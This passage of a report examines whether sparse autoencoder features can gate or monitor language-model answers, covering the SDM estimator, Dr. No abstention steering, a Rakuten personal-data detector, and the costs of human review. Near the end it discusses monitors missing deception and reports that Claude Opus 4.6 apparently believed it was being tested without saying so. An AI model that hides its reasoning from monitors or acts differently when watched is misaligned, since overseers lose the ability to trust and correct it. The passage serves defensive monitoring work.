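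The full method, the SDM estimator, also searches the calibration data for a region where confident predictions are reliable for every label, and rejects everything outside it. Schmaltz tested it on Phi-3.5 Mini, a Microsoft model, with a target accuracy of 95%. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with social media posts as a shifted version of the same task. A separate task used factual statements, with test statements from a different source than the training ones. APS, a conformal method, outputs a set of possible labels, and the gate accepts the answer if the set contains just one label.

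| Text | Softmax: accuracy (share released) | APS: accuracy (share released) | SDM: accuracy (share released) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93% (98%) | 96% (89%) | 99% (68%) |
| Social media posts | 78% (96%) | 85% (77%) | 100% (under 2%) |
| Factual statements | 84% (97%) | 89% (about 50%) | 100% (12%) |

The softmax and conformal gates released most of the social media posts but missed the target by a wide margin. The conformal method failed partly because its guarantee covers all label sets together, not the sets with one label on their own, which is a limitation unrelated to the shift.

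SDM avoided these mistakes mainly by rejecting almost everything. It released only 12% of the answers on the factual statements, or about 29, and finding no mistakes in a sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of almost 10%. The comparison also favours SDM, because the other two gates in the table used the model's own outputs without a trained extra layer. A Bayesian final layer, which also had extra training, released about 7% of the social media posts with 94% accuracy, but was only 88% accurate on the factual statements.

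In online comments under the name A2z, Schmaltz suggests repeating existing SAE research only on inputs that such an estimator rates as reliable. Findings about features come from held-out data, and the restriction would help establish whether they apply to a new input. A gate could similarly apply the misfit threshold only to inputs close to the calibration data and escalate the rest. It could still miss some problems, because an unusual text can produce an activation similar to those in the calibration data.

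### Features as a warning in medical questions

A hackathon project tried to detect and reduce hallucinations in medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It gave the model multiple-choice questions with a student's answer to each, and asked it to judge whether the student was right. Classifiers trained on the most active SAE features predicted which questions the model would get wrong. On 406 test questions, about half of which the model got wrong, the classifiers were around 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

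Using a classifier that correctly identifies 60% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones to decide which answers to hold back would do little to reduce errors. If 26% of answers were wrong, it would hold back 452 of every 1,000, and 19% of the rest would still be wrong.

Steering reduced hallucinations slightly, and only at one strength. Strengthening a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures" cut them by 6% from a baseline of 26%, though it is unclear from the write-up whether this means percentage points. Lower strengths raised the rate to as much as 75%. Steering another feature, about not recommending medical interventions, only increased hallucinations, even though that feature had been useful to the classifiers.

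The team also tried the entity method of Ferrando and colleagues on questions about diseases. Features with labels such as "The assistant needs clarification" were more common on questions the model got wrong. No feature appeared almost only on those questions, so none would reliably warn of a wrong answer.

### Steering a model to abstain

A gate rejects an answer after the model has written it. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, instead steer the model before it answers, so that it abstains when a question has no supported answer. They worked mainly with LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images.

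To find the features, the researchers made 20,000 unanswerable questions, for example by pairing a question with the wrong image, and added 5,000 answerable ones. They kept only the questions that the model handled correctly, then looked for features that were more active when it abstained and others that were more active when it answered. The steering vector adds the directions of the top three abstention features and subtracts those of the top three answering features.

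The strength of the push depends on the input. If $u$ is the average activation of the abstention features at the end of the prompt, the method multiplies the steering vector by

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u - \tau)/T}}$$

where $\tau$ is halfway between the average values of $u$ for abstaining and for answering, and $T$ is a quarter of the gap between them. A typical unanswerable question therefore has $(u - \tau)/T = 2$ and gets 88% of the full push, while a typical answerable one gets 12%. The purpose is to avoid making the model refuse everything.

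Hasanov and colleagues compared this with confidence thresholds and with two forms of steering that don't use a dictionary. Logit bias adds a constant to the raw score of the "unanswerable" option, and dense steering computes its vector from the raw activations. UNK-VQA scores are the harmonic mean of the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions. The other three columns, from the MM-UPD benchmark, show the percentage of question pairs in which the model both answered the solvable version and abstained on the unsolvable one.

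| Method | UNK-VQA | Right option missing | Options don't fit question | Question doesn't fit image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Instruction to abstain | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Best confidence threshold | 37.3 | 41.3 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Logit bias | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Dense steering | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
| Dr. No | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

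Dr. No did best on UNK-VQA and on questions that don't fit the image. It beat dense steering on UNK-VQA by only half a point, so the SAE contributed little there. It did clearly worse than confidence when the right option was missing. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the image and question still imply a sensible answer in these cases, so the model would have to check the options to detect the problem.

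When the answer options didn't fit the question, a confidence threshold and a simple instruction each beat Dr. No, although the paper counts Dr. No's result here among its strongest. Combining Dr. No with the instruction scored 55.5, the best result in this setting. The same combination scored only 7.6 on UNK-VQA, where the model refused nearly every question.

The method transferred to text. On a mix of answerable and unanswerable maths problems, Qwen3.5 2B had a harmonic mean of 77.6 with Dr. No, compared with 76.1 with the best confidence threshold and 71.1 for the unmodified model. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, a simple baseline did better than Dr. No.

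These gains are too small to make Dr. No a safeguard by itself. On UNK-VQA, the steered model still failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions. The method also depends on active features, so if the dictionary has no feature for what makes a question unanswerable, the steering toward abstention stays weak. A misfit score could at least indicate that this might have happened.

### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

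At least one commercial product already uses SAE features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that the company can remove them before further processing. Goodfire is an interpretability company that sells this kind of work, and it reported the results itself.

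A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message. An SAE turns that model's activations into features, and a classifier uses the features to label every token. Rakuten didn't want to train on customers' data, so the classifier learned from synthetic messages. It found more of the personal data in real messages than classifiers that used the raw activations. This contradicts the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and Google DeepMind's team. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons, including a larger shift between training and use, a smaller dictionary relative to the size of the activations, and messages in Japanese. The SAE classifier had no advantage on English messages alone.

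The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96%. The same Llama model scored 51% when prompted to find the personal data. Larger prompted models did about as well as the detector, but they cost 10 to 500 times as much. A much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task found as many complete items as the SAE detector, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire's argument for the SAE is that one set of features can support many detectors.

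This is good evidence that SAE features can be practical in production, but the detector identifies a known kind of text and does not check whether an answer is right. The SAE also describes the second model, so its reconstruction error could show that the detector might be unreliable on a message, but not how well features describe the model that writes the answer.

### What to do when the features fit poorly

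Poor fit is a direct reason to distrust a monitor that uses the features. Suppose 1% of answers involve deception, and a monitor misses 5% of these when the features fit well and 60% when they fit poorly. Suppose also that it never raises a false alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance of deception falls from 1% to about 0.05% when the fit is good, but only to about 0.6% when it is poor.

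Nobody has shown that reconstruction error predicts mistakes better than the model's confidence does, so poor fit alone isn't enough reason to distrust an answer. An operator also needs other evidence, such as low confidence, a conflict with a trusted database, or labelled data showing that poor fit goes with mistakes in this particular use. The gate should therefore treat doubt about how well the features represent the model separately from doubt about the answer.

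| Feature fit | Evidence against the answer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Good | None | Release if the monitor raises no alarm |
| Good | Some | Withhold or escalate, and show the reviewer the active features |
| Poor | None | Run a monitor that doesn't use the features, and release if it raises no alarm |
| Poor | Some | Escalate, and warn the reviewer that the feature explanation may be incomplete |

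The third row has the largest effect on the number of reviews. If a clinic gets many questions in Russian and its SAE has few Russian features, escalating every poor fit would send most of those questions to a person, even if the model answers them well. A linear probe or a second model that reads the answer could replace the feature monitor and would cost much less than human review. Escalation is the safer choice when no substitute monitor exists and a missed behaviour would be serious.

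### Running costs and reviewers

Reading a few features takes almost no extra computation. Hasanov and colleagues measured 847 milliseconds for ten questions with steering and 839 without, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs, and the SAE used an extra 0.5 GiB of memory. A misfit score would take somewhat more computation, because the SAE would have to encode and decode every token of the answer rather than encode only the last token of the prompt.

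Steering tests take far more compute, so an operator could reserve them for answers already flagged by a score that takes less. If a test takes 42 extra runs of the later layers but only 5% of answers need it, the average is 2.1 extra runs per answer. However, either stage can miss mistakes. If the first score flags 80% of wrong answers and the steering test confirms 75% of those, the two stages together catch only 60%.

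Reviewers are likely to cost more than computation. At 10,000 answers a day, the gate in the earlier example would send 1,950 to reviewers. At five minutes each, those answers would take about 160 hours to review, which is a day's work for 20 full-time reviewers. They would find that 69% of those answers were right.

A more accurate model can make reviewers less careful, because fewer of the answers they check are wrong. If only 1% of answers were wrong and the gate worked as before, it would hold back about 155 of every 1,000 answers, and 6 of those would be wrong. Reviewers who find one mistake in about 26 answers may start to approve them out of habit. In the original example, if reviewers missed a fifth of the 60 wrong answers they saw, 12 more mistakes would get through, raising the total from 40 to 52.

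### Fallback checks

The simplest way to monitor a gate is to count the answers it holds back. If it normally holds back 195 per 1,000, random variation would rarely take the count above 220 or below 170. A day with 250 suggests that the questions have changed, and the operator can see this without knowing which answers were right. A shift that raises the error rate without changing the scores would not affect this count, so people also need to check a random sample of released answers. Checking 299 answers at 20 a day takes 15 days.

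The operator also needs rules for when the checks fail. If the review queue is full, the gate should withhold answers instead of releasing them. If anyone replaces the model or the SAE, the old threshold no longer applies. Every answer should then go through another check until there is enough new calibration data.

Monitors that read a model's activations are becoming more important because the model's written reasoning may reveal less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but warns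 that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used these descriptions when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Like an SAE, the tool leaves a reconstruction error, so a gate could flag activations that the description fails to capture. A low error would not prove the description accurate, because training rewards good reconstruction but does not directly reward accuracy.
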